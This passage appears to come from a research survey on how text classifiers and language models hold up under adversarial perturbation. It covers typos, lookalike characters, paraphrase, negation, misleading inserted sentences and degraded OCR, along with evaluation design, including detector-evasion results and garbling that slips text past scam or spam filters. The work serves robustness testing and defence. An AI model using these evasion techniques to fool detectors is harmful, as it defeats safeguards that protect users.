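The best detector was a fine-tuned ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT, which caught 94.3% of machine-written texts at a 1% false positive rate. The researchers then trained it adversarially with character-, word- and sentence-level changes, and compared this with a defence they call Perturbation-Invariant Feature Engineering (PIFE).

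| Change to the text | Adversarial training (%) | PIFE (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invisible characters | 98.7 | 99.9 |
| Deleted characters | 84.3 | 97.6 |
| Keyboard typos | 70.0 | 94.8 |
| Lookalike letters | 43.5 | 92.1 |
| Synonyms | 69.6 | 91.5 |
| Paraphrase | 51.2 | 85.4 |
| Mixed sentence-level changes | 48.8 | 82.6 |

*Modeling the Attack* concludes that adversarial training protects against surface noise but fails once an attack rewrites sentences, and calls this limit a "semantic evasion threshold". The first two rows of the table fit that description, but the others fit it less well. Lookalike letters did more harm than paraphrase, and typos did as much harm as synonyms. The test set contained only about 109 texts by people, so the cutoff for a 1% false positive rate allows roughly one false alarm and depends on one or two unusual texts.

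PIFE first converts the text to a standard form, which should undo tricks such as lookalike letters. It then measures how much the converted text differs from the original, using Levenshtein distance, embedding similarity and several measures of word overlap. The classifier receives these measurements along with the text and can learn that a large difference suggests tampering.

This could plausibly work for odd characters. It is less clear why it recovered 34 points under paraphrase, since a fluent paraphrase has no odd spelling to correct, and *Modeling the Attack* doesn't explain how the standard form would reveal a paraphrase. PIFE could also wrongly flag a person who makes many typos. All the altered texts in the adversarial training set were machine-written, so if PIFE learned from the same set, it may treat signs of alteration as evidence of a machine.

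### Is level 2 harder than level 1?

These results suggest that the answer depends on the classifier. Typos did more harm than paraphrase in Brittlebench, but the reverse was true for the ModernBERT detector. The answer also depends on how heavily each study applied its edits, which varied even among edits that could all be called "typos". Brittlebench gave every word a 50% chance of a typo, while the lighter tests by Zhu and colleagues affected a tenth of the words and King and colleagues' level 1 affected only about 6%.

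Tran built the *perturber* catalogue partly to solve this problem. If two laboratories test different classifiers with the same catalogue entry, settings and random seed, a difference in the results can't come from different definitions of a typo. The catalogue also includes Brittlebench's versions of ten edits, so testers can compare their results with that study. The synonym edit in *perturber* chooses replacements by the word's sense in context, which addresses the fault that Chiang and Lee found in PWWS.

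The shared definitions are weakest for paraphrase. Sixteen of the edits call a language model and can return different text each time, so laboratories would have to exchange the finished texts to be sure they were testing the same thing. Tran also used only six source texts to check whether the edits keep the meaning.

Light typos may be more effective than synonyms when an attacker can search for the best edit. *Adv-BERT* found that one typo in the most influential word made BERT misclassify about a quarter of the film reviews it had classified correctly. The strict version of TextFooler succeeded on only 10.6% of film reviews, even though it could change several words. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different collections and search methods.

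King and colleagues' level 2 texts came from a language model that didn't search for a classifier's weak points, so Brittlebench's paraphrases are a better guide to their effect than TextFooler's successful attacks. But level 2 keeps the noise and adds synonyms to it. When Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of edits to questions for Qwen3-8B, the second edit usually lowered accuracy further, and some pairs reduced it by up to about 45%. A classifier could therefore do worse at level 2 even if synonyms alone hardly affect it. To separate the two causes, a tester would need a version with the synonyms but without the typos.

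## What is the right answer once the meaning has changed?

At levels 1 and 2, a classifier that changes its answer has usually made a mistake, because the text still means much the same. Levels 3 and 4 alter the meaning on purpose, so a different answer may be correct. The level 4 version of the film review, for example, turned a "warm and funny" story into a "cold and tedious" one, so the right label changed from "positive" to "negative". A test that keeps the original label counts the right answer as a failure, and if every review were fully inverted, a perfect classifier would score 0%.

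### Fickle and obstinate errors

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, distinguish two errors. A *fickle* error is a changed answer when the right answer has stayed the same. An *obstinate* error is an unchanged answer when the right answer has changed. Let x be a text that the classifier labels correctly and x̃ the altered version. If f gives the classifier's answer and O the correct one, then

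$$\text{fickle: } f(\tilde{x}) \neq f(x),\; O(\tilde{x}) = O(x) \qquad\qquad \text{obstinate: } f(\tilde{x}) = f(x),\; O(\tilde{x}) \neq O(x)$$

For a film review that was originally positive, this gives four possible outcomes:

| | The right label is still "positive" | The right label is now "negative" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier answers "positive" | Correct | Obstinate error |
| Classifier answers "negative" | Fickle error | Correct |

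A test has to measure both errors because one is easy to avoid. A classifier that labels everything "positive" never makes a fickle error. With more than two labels, a classifier can also be right to change its answer but choose the wrong new label.

An example in Chen and colleagues shows both errors in a single classifier that decides whether two questions are duplicates. It correctly matched a question about the difference between analog and digital systems with a reworded version. Changing "digital" to "digitized" made it stop labeling the questions as duplicates. When "difference" became "sameness", it still labeled them as duplicates, and its confidence rose from 92.2% to 97.6%.

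Reversing a statement doesn't always change the label. Chen and colleagues give the sentence "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun", from which it follows that "we should have some outdoor activities". Changing "great" to "bad" makes the sentence odd, but the conclusion still follows because it depends on the second half. So a tester can't flip every label at level 4.

### Did the author rewrite the text, or did a machine misread it?

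The right label also depends on what reversed the text's meaning. If a reviewer edits a review to call the film "cold" instead of "warm", readers see the new opinion and the right label is "negative". If the review is an image that shows "warm" and OCR software returns "cold", people still see praise, so the right label is still "positive", even though the classifier receives the same string in both cases.

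King and colleagues altered only the text that OCR had extracted, so they were testing how a detector handles a misread page. They assume that a scammer must keep the visual parts of the scam and can add only noise that visitors won't notice. Even if the altered text reads "Your computer is safe", the screen still shows the virus warning. "Malicious" is therefore still the right answer at all five levels, and a detector that switches to "harmless" has failed. They aimed to keep the altered text plausible to a human reader, but this matters little here because no visitor sees it.

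A classifier that receives only the string can't solve this problem, because "Your computer is safe" could come from a genuine antivirus page or a misread scam page. The detector in the scam-page study also receives the screenshot, so it has some evidence that the string is wrong. Its level 4 result measures how well the whole pipeline handles bad OCR, and is weak evidence of whether the language model understands negation.

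The distinction matters for training too. If OCR errors reverse the meaning of a scam text, it makes sense to train a scam detector to label it "malicious" anyway. But a film-review classifier trained on rewritten reviews with their original labels would learn that "dreadful" is praise.

### Insertions that leave the answer intact

A misleading insertion doesn't necessarily change the right answer, because the original statements are still there. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, built a test on this idea using questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, where the answer is always a phrase from the paragraph. One question was which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gives the answer, John Elway. They added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV," which has no bearing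 on the question, and one system changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

They produced the insertions in four steps:

1. A program alters the question so that it asks about something else. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. It picks a false answer from a prepared list, in this case "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement, "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
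4. Crowd workers correct the grammar, and other workers discard any sentence that is ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer.

The test then tried the remaining sentences on each system and kept the one that produced the worst answer. The average score of 16 systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4, where 100 means every answer matches the correct one word for word. People's scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of that drop comes from counting the worst of up to five attempts. With one randomly chosen insertion, people scored 89.2 and the systems averaged about 47.

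Of the new wrong answers given by the four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% came from the inserted sentence, compared with 27.3% of people's. Nearly all the insertions were valid, since a manual check of 100 failures found only one inserted sentence that could count as an answer to the question.

These errors are fickle if judged by the outcome, since the system changed its answer when it should have kept it. But Jia and Liang trace them to the opposite weakness, obstinacy. The systems did not react to a change in meaning, and treated a sentence about "Champ Bowl XXXIV" as if it were about Super Bowl XXXIII.

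Training on such insertions helped only against insertions of the same kind. It raised one system's score on the original adversarial test from 34.8 to 70.4. But the retrained system scored only 39.2 when Jia and Liang put the inserted sentence at the start of the paragraph and used different false answers, probably because it had learned to ignore the last sentence. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) found that training on much more varied insertions made systems more robust.

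Those systems are long out of date, but misleading text also disrupted much stronger models from 2025. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added text to questions from 11 datasets. It was either a random document, an unrelated chat history, or a misleading passage that a language model had written for that question. These are the scores for Gemini-2.5-Pro:

| Added text | Average of all datasets | Questions across several documents | Competition mathematics |
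| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.8 | 84.0 | 87.7 |
| Random document | 70.8 | 81.0 | 81.3 |
| Unrelated chat history | 62.5 | 82.8 | 83.3 |
| Misleading passage | 48.0 | 33.0 | 83.2 |

The averages exaggerate the drop somewhat, because Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which gives low scores extra weight. An ordinary average of the same scores falls from about 80 to 57. Misleading passages lowered scores greatly when the model had to find facts in documents, but hardly more than random text did in mathematics, where the question contains everything needed. Which type of passage lowers scores more also varies between models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 63.3 on the questions across several documents with misleading passages, but 41.0 with random ones.

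Lee and colleagues removed passages that helped with the answer, whereas Jia and Liang had also removed sentences that contradicted it. An unhelpful passage can still give a reader reason to doubt the right answer, so some of the lost points may not be clear errors.

Merely adding irrelevant material often has little effect on accuracy. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested open-weight models on four-step deductions with irrelevant rules mixed in. Most models remained stable with 32 irrelevant rules, and several made no mistakes with 128. However, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model fell to 65% accuracy with 64.

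At the other extreme, an insertion can make it impossible to tell which answer is right. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to find a number stated in a long text. Adding numbers with a different label, such as "backup code", did not reduce accuracy. Adding one sentence identical to the correct one except for the number reduced accuracy from 100% to 67%, and adding two reduced it to 33%. A reader who saw the same sentence with two or three different numbers could only guess, and would be right half or a third of the time. The model's results are close to those rates, given only about 15 trials per setting. They are better evidence that the question had become unanswerable than that the model had failed.

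### Tests in which the right answer changes

Some tests change the meaning deliberately and update the correct label. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to examples from ten datasets, usually to change the right answer. The edited versions of an example form its contrast set. The editors worked without looking at a model's answers, so that the edits wouldn't target one model's weaknesses. Gardner and colleagues describe adversarial examples as "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets, since they are supposed to change the model's answer but not the right one.

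On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the edited versions. People scored 94.3% and 93.9%, so the edited reviews weren't simply harder to understand. Gardner and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets the original *and* every edited version right. BERT's was 77.8%. Each film review had one edited version, so these three figures imply that BERT almost never got both versions wrong. In nearly all of the remaining 22% of pairs, it must have made the obstinate error of giving the same label to two reviews with opposite opinions.

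In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019), crowd workers rewrote film reviews so that the opposite label applied. They had to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. Some replaced adjectives or changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. Others added sarcasm, such as by putting "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks.

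Scoring the rewritten reviews against their original labels can give very misleading results. The final column, which wasn't part of the study, shows the accuracy each classifier would have had under that rule. Because every label flipped, this is 100% minus the real accuracy. The linear classifier uses weighted word counts, and the Bi-LSTM is an older kind of neural network that processes words in order.

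| Classifier | Original reviews (%) | Rewritten reviews, new labels (%) | Rewritten reviews, old labels (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear classifier | 80.0 | 51.0 | 49.0 |
| Bi-LSTM | 79.3 | 55.7 | 44.3 |
| BERT | 87.4 | 82.2 | 17.8 |
| BERT, also trained on rewritten reviews | 88.5 | 95.1 | 4.9 |

Scoring the rewritten reviews against their old labels reverses the ranking of the classifiers. The linear classifier, which does no better than guessing on these reviews, looks the most robust, and the best classifier looks almost useless.

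Kaushik and colleagues attribute the linear classifier's failure to the words it had learned to rely on. It associated "romantic" with good reviews and "horror" with bad ones. The workers had no reason to change a film's genre, so those words stayed when they reversed the opinion. Training on both versions of each review breaks the association, because "horror" then appears equally often with both labels. Having more examples doesn't fully explain the improvement. When trained on the same number of reviews, all originals, the linear classifier reached only 54.3% on the rewritten ones, compared with 87.3% after training on both kinds.

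A third approach doesn't require an exact new label. CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*, includes invariance tests and directional tests. An invariance test makes a label-preserving edit, such as a typo, and passes if the answer stays the same. A directional test specifies which way the answer may change. If a tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline, the sentiment score shouldn't become more positive. Google's sentiment service failed this test on 34.6% of tweets, Amazon's on 5.0% and Microsoft's on 0.8%.

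Directional tests suit level 3 well. In the earlier example, the reviewer praises the film but adds that "many viewers left early". People might disagree about whether the review is still positive or now mixed, but the remark clearly shouldn't make it *more* positive.

### Does fixing one error make the other worse?

A classifier can learn to ignore changes that should alter its answer. Chen and colleagues tested this on the inference task, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. One attack swapped words for supposed synonyms to provoke fickle errors, in which the model wrongly changes its answer. Another replaced a single word with its antonym to provoke obstinate errors, in which the model gives the same answer even though the correct one has changed. They compared ordinary training with three alternatives. A2T is a conventional form of adversarial training,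 while SAFER randomly replaces words with supposed synonyms throughout training. Their own method, balanced adversarial training, teaches the model to give synonym versions of a text similar vectors and antonym versions different ones. The table shows the results for BERT.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered text (%) | Success of synonym attack (%) | Success of antonym attack (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
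| Ordinary | 84.0 | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| A2T | 84.4 | 21.7 | 56.5 |
| SAFER | 83.8 | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| Balanced | 84.7 | 25.7 | 34.3 |

SAFER gave the best protection against synonym attacks but made the model more vulnerable to antonym attacks. The same happened with RoBERTa, where the antonym attack's success rate rose from 55.9% to 67.2%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between distance and meaning. Training a model to treat nearby texts alike is harmful if replacing a word with its antonym yields a text closer to the original than a faithful rewording is, which can happen when closeness is measured by embedding similarity.

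The trade-off doesn't always occur. A2T reduced fickle errors without increasing obstinate ones here, and on duplicate questions it reduced both for BERT. When Chen and colleagues used negation instead of antonyms, SAFER showed a trade-off on duplicate questions but no significant one on inference. SAFER's synonym lists may also be part of its problem, because they are built from words with similar vectors. Words like "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts and can have similar vectors, so the training may sometimes have taught the model to ignore real antonyms.

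The balanced method lowers both attacks' success rates compared with ordinary training, but it protects less well against synonyms than SAFER does. The study covers only sentence-pair tasks, where one antonym is likely to change the relation between the sentences. Even in these tasks, an antonym doesn't always change the correct label.

### How well do current models handle negation?

Older sentiment classifiers often handled typos much better than negation. Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial services, BERT and RoBERTa. Swapping two neighbouring letters changed their predictions in only 4% to 10% of cases. But the commercial services and BERT wrongly labelled sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" as negative 85% to 100% of the time. RoBERTa did so only 7% of the time.

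Far more capable models still make mistakes with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) negated questions that a model had answered correctly. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is *not* the capital of Spain?", so repeating "Madrid" would be wrong and any other city would be a suitable answer. The table gives the share of cases in which the answer changed, averaged over several datasets.

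| Model | Answer changed (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9 |

Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues examined the inner workings of four open-weight models to find out why. The word "not" weakens the parts of the network that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens others that favour an alternative, such as "Paris". If the support for "Madrid" is very strong, it remains the top answer despite the weakening.

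These figures probably overstate how often the same models would misread a negated film review. People often write "not good" in reviews but rarely ask what isn't the capital of a country, so a model may answer the capital question as if the "not" were a mistake. But *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) also found that most models were almost perfect on positive prompts and significantly worse on negated ones. The negation affected the models' internal activity, but often too little to change the final answer.

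The wording of the negation also matters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy on statements with the same meaning, depending on whether they used "not" or a negative prefix. A level 4 text full of antonyms could therefore give different results from one full of "not"s. King and colleagues' level 4 prompt did not specify which gpt-4.1-mini should use.

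### A scoring rule for each level

For a misread page, the original label is right at every level, because people still see the original text. Running the classifier on the correct text too separates errors caused by OCR from those the classifier would have made anyway. At level 5, the string may contain almost nothing useful, so a detector that still gives the right answer must be relying mainly on the screenshot.

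For a text that its author has rewritten, the right label is the one that readers give the new version. Those readers should see it without the original, which might influence them. The rule used to filter AdvGLUE, agreement by at least four of five annotators, would work here if it accepted a new label as well as the old one. Testers can then report fickle errors as a share of the texts whose label stayed the same, and obstinate errors as a share of those whose label changed. In practice, this means:

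| Level | How to score a rewritten text |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Keep the original label and count a changed answer as an error. Leave out typos that create a different fact, such as 84 for 48. |
| 2 | Do the same, after readers have confirmed that the synonyms haven't changed the label. |
| 3 | Keep the original label if the insertion leaves the answer intact, and use the new one if readers agree that it has changed. If they disagree, test only whether the score moves in the wrong direction. |
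| 4 | Use the readers' new label, usually the opposite one, and count an unchanged answer as an error wherever the label has changed. |
| 5 | Use a label only if readers can agree on one. Otherwise there is no right answer, and the text shouldn't count towards accuracy. |

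## Can models read text that people can barely read?

A wrong answer on a level 5 text shows a weakness only if people can still read the text. The classifier's score doesn't measure this, so a level 5 test needs a human baseline, in which people try to read the same altered texts.

The human baseline has to cover damage to both the words and the meaning of the text. A patient reader could turn the level 5 film review ("Teh flim c0ld nto wram ...") into "The film cold not warm two lead dreadful story excellent and" and still not know what was excellent. Most research on legibility tests only whether readers can recover the words, so a level 5 baseline also has to include questions about what the text means.

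### How people judge legibility

For *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023), Seth, Stureborg and colleagues collected about 30,000 legibility judgments from crowd workers. A program replaced some letters in common English words with similar-looking characters from over 100 scripts. Workers saw two altered versions of the same word, without the original, and either chose the more legible one or answered that both were equally legible or that neither was legible. After each round, the program made the two versions harder to tell apart. Three people judged each pair in the test set, and at least two of them agreed on 93% of the pairs.

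The workers never had to write down the word, so someone who confidently misread it would count as finding it legible. "Ban" looks like a perfect word if you don't know the original was "man". Seth and colleagues left out words of fewer than four letters for this reason. They also showed each word without a sentence around it, so their data probably underestimate what people can read in context.

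They used the judgments to train a legibility predictor. It computes a score from a picture of the altered word next to the original, and a score above zero means "legible". Its F1 score, which combines the share of its "legible" labels that are correct with the share of legible words it finds, was 0.91. Calling every word legible would give 0.68. A simpler predictor that used only the share of letters replaced and how far the replacements were from the original letters did no better than 0.68, so the amount of change is a poor predictor of whether people can read a word. The main predictor's F1 fell to 0.73 for words with more than 40% of their letters replaced, so it is least reliable on the heavily damaged words in a level 5 test.

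Seth and colleagues then altered 2,000 Wikipedia comments, using the predictor to keep the changes legible, and gave them to Detoxify, a BERT-based toxicity classifier. When few letters changed, the legible replacements harmed Detoxify's performance more than VIPER, an earlier lookalike attack, did. When many letters changed, VIPER's text became very hard to read, which made Detoxify's errors on it much less meaningful. Detoxify's scores are now dated, but the comparison shows that an attack can look strong merely because it makes the text unreadable.

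### Spellings that people chose themselves

There is some evidence that people can read human-written alterations, because their writers usually wanted to be understood. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) extracted over 600,000 such alterations from 18 million sentences, mostly posted online. They looked for spellings that sound like a known word and differ from it by only a few letters. People capitalise part of a word ("democRATs"), split it with hyphens ("de-pres-sion"), repeat letters ("diiirty") or spell it by sound ("republikan").

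Attack programs follow fixed rules instead, and much of what they produce seems to be rare in real writing. Le, Lee and colleagues generated variants of over 3,000 offensive words and searched for them in 34 million online news comments. They found only 7.1% of the variants made by TextBugger, an attack meant to imitate human typos, and under 0.3% of those made by VIPER and DeepWordBug. They found 56% of the human-written spellings, but this is less surprising because those spellings came from similar comments.

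Crowd workers also judged whether texts altered with the human spellings or with TextBugger kept the original meaning better. Their average preference for the human spellings was 0.82, where 0.5 would mean no preference. TextBugger sometimes produced a different real word, such as "dub" for "dumb". The human spellings could still mislead classifiers of the time. When these spellings replaced half the words in a sentence, the precision of Perspective, a widely used toxicity service, fell from 0.95 to 0.82.

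### Recovering single words

Moffett and Dhingra (2025), in *Close or Cloze?*, gave people and models the stricter task of writing down the original word. They combined nine attack strategies, including those of Seth and colleagues and several from Eger and Benz's earlier comparison. Three phonetic strategies replace letters with others that sound alike, three strategies imitate typos, and three visual strategies use lookalike characters. Five people each tried 500 words, with no sentence for context. In the results below, the models had no examples to learn from. Aspell is an ordinary spell-checker.

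| Reader | Phonetic (% recovered) | Typos (%) | Visual (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 72.3 | 56.9 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4 | 69.4 | 66.2 | 74.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.9 | 59.9 | 62.2 |
| PaLM 2 | 73.5 | 56.0 | 54.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 56.6 | 54.7 | 40.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.2 | 50.0 | 32.8 |
| Aspell | 65.8 | 47.2 | 37.9 |

People failed on about a third of the words, so a model that recovers 60% may be failing mostly on the same words. It may instead be failing on words that people read easily, and only a word-by-word comparison would show which. The open models scored 20 to 30 points below people on lookalike characters, which is clearer evidence of a weakness.

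GPT-4's lead doesn't show that it could read better than a careful person. The participants typed their answers, so their spelling mistakes counted as failures, and they worked through hundreds of words in a row.

Context helped Llama 2 13B recover altered words, but the model still missed some. Moffett and Dhingra put single altered words back into the abstracts of academic papers. The model then recovered 50% of the visually altered words it had missed when they appeared alone, and 92% of those it had already recovered.

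They also altered half the words in social media comments. Mistral 7B's average AUROC for detecting hateful, offensive and toxic comments fell from 0.80 to 0.65 under visual attacks. The score rose to 0.77 when a small model that reads raw bytes repaired the words with unusual characters beforehand, so most of the loss came from words Mistral could not read. But nobody relabelled the altered comments, so part of the original drop may come from comments whose meaning had become unclear.

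### Why scrambled words lose so little information

If a model ignores the order of the letters inside a word, "form" and "from" become identical. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, asked why this doesn't cause more confusion. They kept the first and last letters of every word in the British National Corpus and sorted the letters in between alphabetically. Of about 1.1 million distinct words, only 1,372 became identical to another word. Sorting all the letters raised the number to 13,904, still just over 1%.

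Words that collide usually appear in different contexts. Sperduti and Moreo hid such words in real sentences and had BERT choose among the candidates. It chose correctly about 97% of the time under both kinds of sorting, but when the hidden word was "spectre", it chose that over "sceptre" in only 39% of cases. The rest of each sentence was intact, whereas in a level 5 text the neighbouring words would be damaged too.

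They also trained small versions of BERT from scratch on sorted text. The model trained on ordinary text averaged 0.712 on eight language tasks, and the one trained on text with sorted inner letters averaged 0.675. Four times as much training raised the second model's average to 0.709. The model trained on text with all letters sorted stayed at about 0.69, which suggests that the first and last letters carry information that training can't replace.

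Sorting always turns "people" into "pelope", so these models could learn a new spelling for each word. Random scrambling produces a different string each time, and the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary model can read those strings. It does suggest a defence, since a system that sorts the inner letters of its training texts and every input would be immune to any shuffling of those letters.

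*Word Form Matters* (2025) compared ordinary Llama models' internal vectors for scrambled words with those for the originals. The final-layer vectors almost matched when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.5 when all of them were. Removing the rest of the sentence made little difference, so the models seemed to rely on the letters far more than on context. But the test words all had at least ten letters, and few other words could be confused with them, so context had little to add.

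### Text that a model can read and people can't

*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) found that popular language models recognise many lookalike characters but fail to recognise some that people read easily, including one version of the digit 7.

Distorting words may lower models' accuracy less than removing them. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) damaged 10% to 100% of the main text in questions for five models, including Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B, but left the answers intact. Deleting words or replacing them with words like "the" lowered accuracy most. Shuffling the letters inside words lowered it less, and inserting irrelevant sentences lowered it least.

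Models also read some texts better than people do. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026), Zhu, Peng and colleagues had language models compress long documents into a dense mixture of abbreviations, symbols, emoji and several languages. University students answered fewer questions correctly from the compressed versions than from the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy stayed high. That comparison used only ten documents with three questions each. In a larger test with 214 questions, Gemini answered 97% correctly from the originals and 93% from versions that GPT-5.4 had compressed.

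The compressed texts were written to preserve information, whereas a level 5 prompt is an instruction to obscure it. Even so, people's failure to read a text doesn't prove that it is meaningless. A human baseline shows whether a model's failure matters, but if the model gives the right label where people can't, it may have read the text or guessed correctly.

### Confident labels for damaged sentences

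A model can also make the opposite mistake of confidently labelling text that no longer supports any label. *Word Form Matters* summarises a 2021 study in which Gupta and colleagues found that BERT often made high-confidence predictions even when the word order was severely disrupted.

Talman and colleagues showed in 2021 and 2022 how much accuracy can survive such damage. They removed whole classes of words from pairs of sentences in MNLI, a standard collection for the inference task. People found many of the resulting pairs difficult or impossible to label. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, repeated the experiments and added eight large language models. To compare models, they calculated the share of the lead over guessing that each one kept:

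$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

Here s is the accuracy on perturbed or clean text, and c is the accuracy of guessing, 33.3% for three labels. Removing nouns lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI from 87.8% to 72.8%, so R was 72%. On ANLI, a collection whose writers tried to fool strong models, R was only 24%. For the seven language models that answered without reasoning first, R was also higher on MNLI (36% to 70%) than on ANLI (14% to 29%).

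One possible explanation is that the models saw MNLI in training and recognised the damaged pairs. Another is that the remaining words reveal the answer. In MNLI, for example, a "not" or "never" in the second sentence often signals a contradiction, regardless of the first sentence. To distinguish between these explanations, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis created new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some followed MNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known cues.

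When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their lead on the MNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). When everything except nouns and verbs was removed, including words such as "not", all seven models tested kept less of their lead on the MNLI-style pairs (42% to 59%) than on the others (62% to 74%). Memorisation can't explain this reversal, since the pairs were new. The exact percentages are uncertain because most pairs had only one human annotator, but the reversal would be expected if the models use the cue words that remain.

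Damaged text also pushed some models towards a default answer. When the nouns were removed, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to 96–99% of the items in three collections. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so for 87% of MNLI items, compared with 52% on clean text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score over all the items before choosing the highest. The correction raised DeepSeek's R from 22% to 49%, so its scores contained information that its final answers did not reflect.

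A model may be able to answer questions correctly without the text. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence passages from yes-or-no questions about biomedicine, five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, most likely because they had already learned the answers.

### Telling recovery from keywords and guesses

A good score at level 5 can mean that the model recovered the words, relied on a few surviving keywords, or made a default guess that happened to be right. A spam filter that labels all garbled text as spam would catch every garbled spam message, but it would also flag every garbled message from a friend. A test needs equally damaged texts from both classes to reveal this.

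Further versions of each text can separate the three explanations. In one version, the tester deletes every damaged word and leaves the intact ones. In another, the tester deletes the intact words and leaves the damaged ones. The expected results are:

| Test | The model recovers words | It uses surviving keywords | It guesses a default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write out the original words | Mostly right | Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong |
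| Label the intact words alone | Accuracy falls | Accuracy hardly changes | Usually the same label |
| Label the damaged words alone | Accuracy stays well above chance | Accuracy falls to about chance | Usually the same label |
| Label damaged texts from both classes | Labels differ by class | Labels differ by class | Usually the same label |

Random strings of the same length would show which label the model gives by default. Real models will probably mix the three strategies, so the tester should compare results for each text as well as on average. The first row doesn't apply to a classifier that can't write text. If the classifier has another input, such as a screenshot, the tester should blank it out.

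People should do the same tasks as the models. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) is a useful example for the first task. It gave people and language models the same scrambled expressions, scored both on whether they recovered the original exactly, and recorded people's response times and confidence. For level 5, readers should also label the text, with "can't tell" as an option.

The model needs that option too, because if it must always choose a label, its guesses look like judgments. A simple way to provide it is to withhold the label when the model's confidence is low. In *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax* (2026), a sentiment classifier withheld its answer on the 14% of reviews where its confidence was below 0.6. Its accuracy was 88.9% on the reviews it labeled, compared with 82.2% on all reviews, and would have been 41.3% on the withheld ones. Those were ordinary reviews, though,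 and a confidence threshold won't filter out nonsense if the model is confident about it.

Garg and Beck predicted failures from activity in a language model's first layer. Flagging the riskiest 10% of inputs caught about 26% of the failures, 2.6 times as many as random flagging would.

A model is right to abstain when people can't label the text either, but abstaining on text they can label is an error. Testers should report how often each happens, since a model that always abstains never gives a wrong label. In a spam filter or scam detector, an abstention also has to trigger another check. If the system treated text as harmless whenever the model abstained, an attacker could get a message through by garbling it enough.

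## How does OCR fare as the image gets worse?

King and colleagues altered text that OCR had already extracted. Other researchers distort the image before OCR, so that the software produces the errors itself. They usually increase the distortion in steps and expect each step to make the text harder to read. This is often true within one kind of distortion, but not when a test compares different kinds, such as blur and darkness.

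### From pessimal print to severity scales

In 2001, researchers proposed "pessimal print", text degraded so badly that OCR software would fail on it while people could still read it. Text CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites asked visitors to type before registering, relied on the same difference in reading ability. A program picked a word and a typeface, drew the word as an image and degraded it. The designers needed only one strength of distortion, at which OCR software failed and people could still read the word.

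Comparing how robust different systems are takes several strengths. ImageNet-C (2019) set the pattern by distorting photographs with noise, blur, weather effects and other changes, each at five severities. It scores a model on distortion *c* by adding up the error rates E at all severities *s* and dividing by the total for a reference model:

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_s E^{\text{model}}_{c,s}}{\sum_s E^{\text{ref}}_{c,s}}$$

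A model can do well on this score just by being accurate on clean images. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, calculated a version of it for nine vision-language models that answered questions about images. Averaged over 49 distortions, the best model made 62.9% as many errors as the reference model. It also made 63% as many on undistorted images, so its good score is almost no evidence of how well it copes with distortion.

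### How OCR-Robust measures the damage

*How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing each model with its own results on clean images. Its test, OCR-Robust, has 812 samples. Each pairs an image with a question that the model can answer only by reading the image and reasoning about it, so the score is the share of right answers, not transcription accuracy. One part of the test has 482 samples covering documents, receipts, street signs, handwriting, screenshots and written mathematics. The other has 150 charts, 100 tables and 80 geometry diagrams.

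Sixteen of the 18 systems tested are vision-language models that receive the image directly. In the other two, OCR software extracts the text and a language model answers from the text alone.

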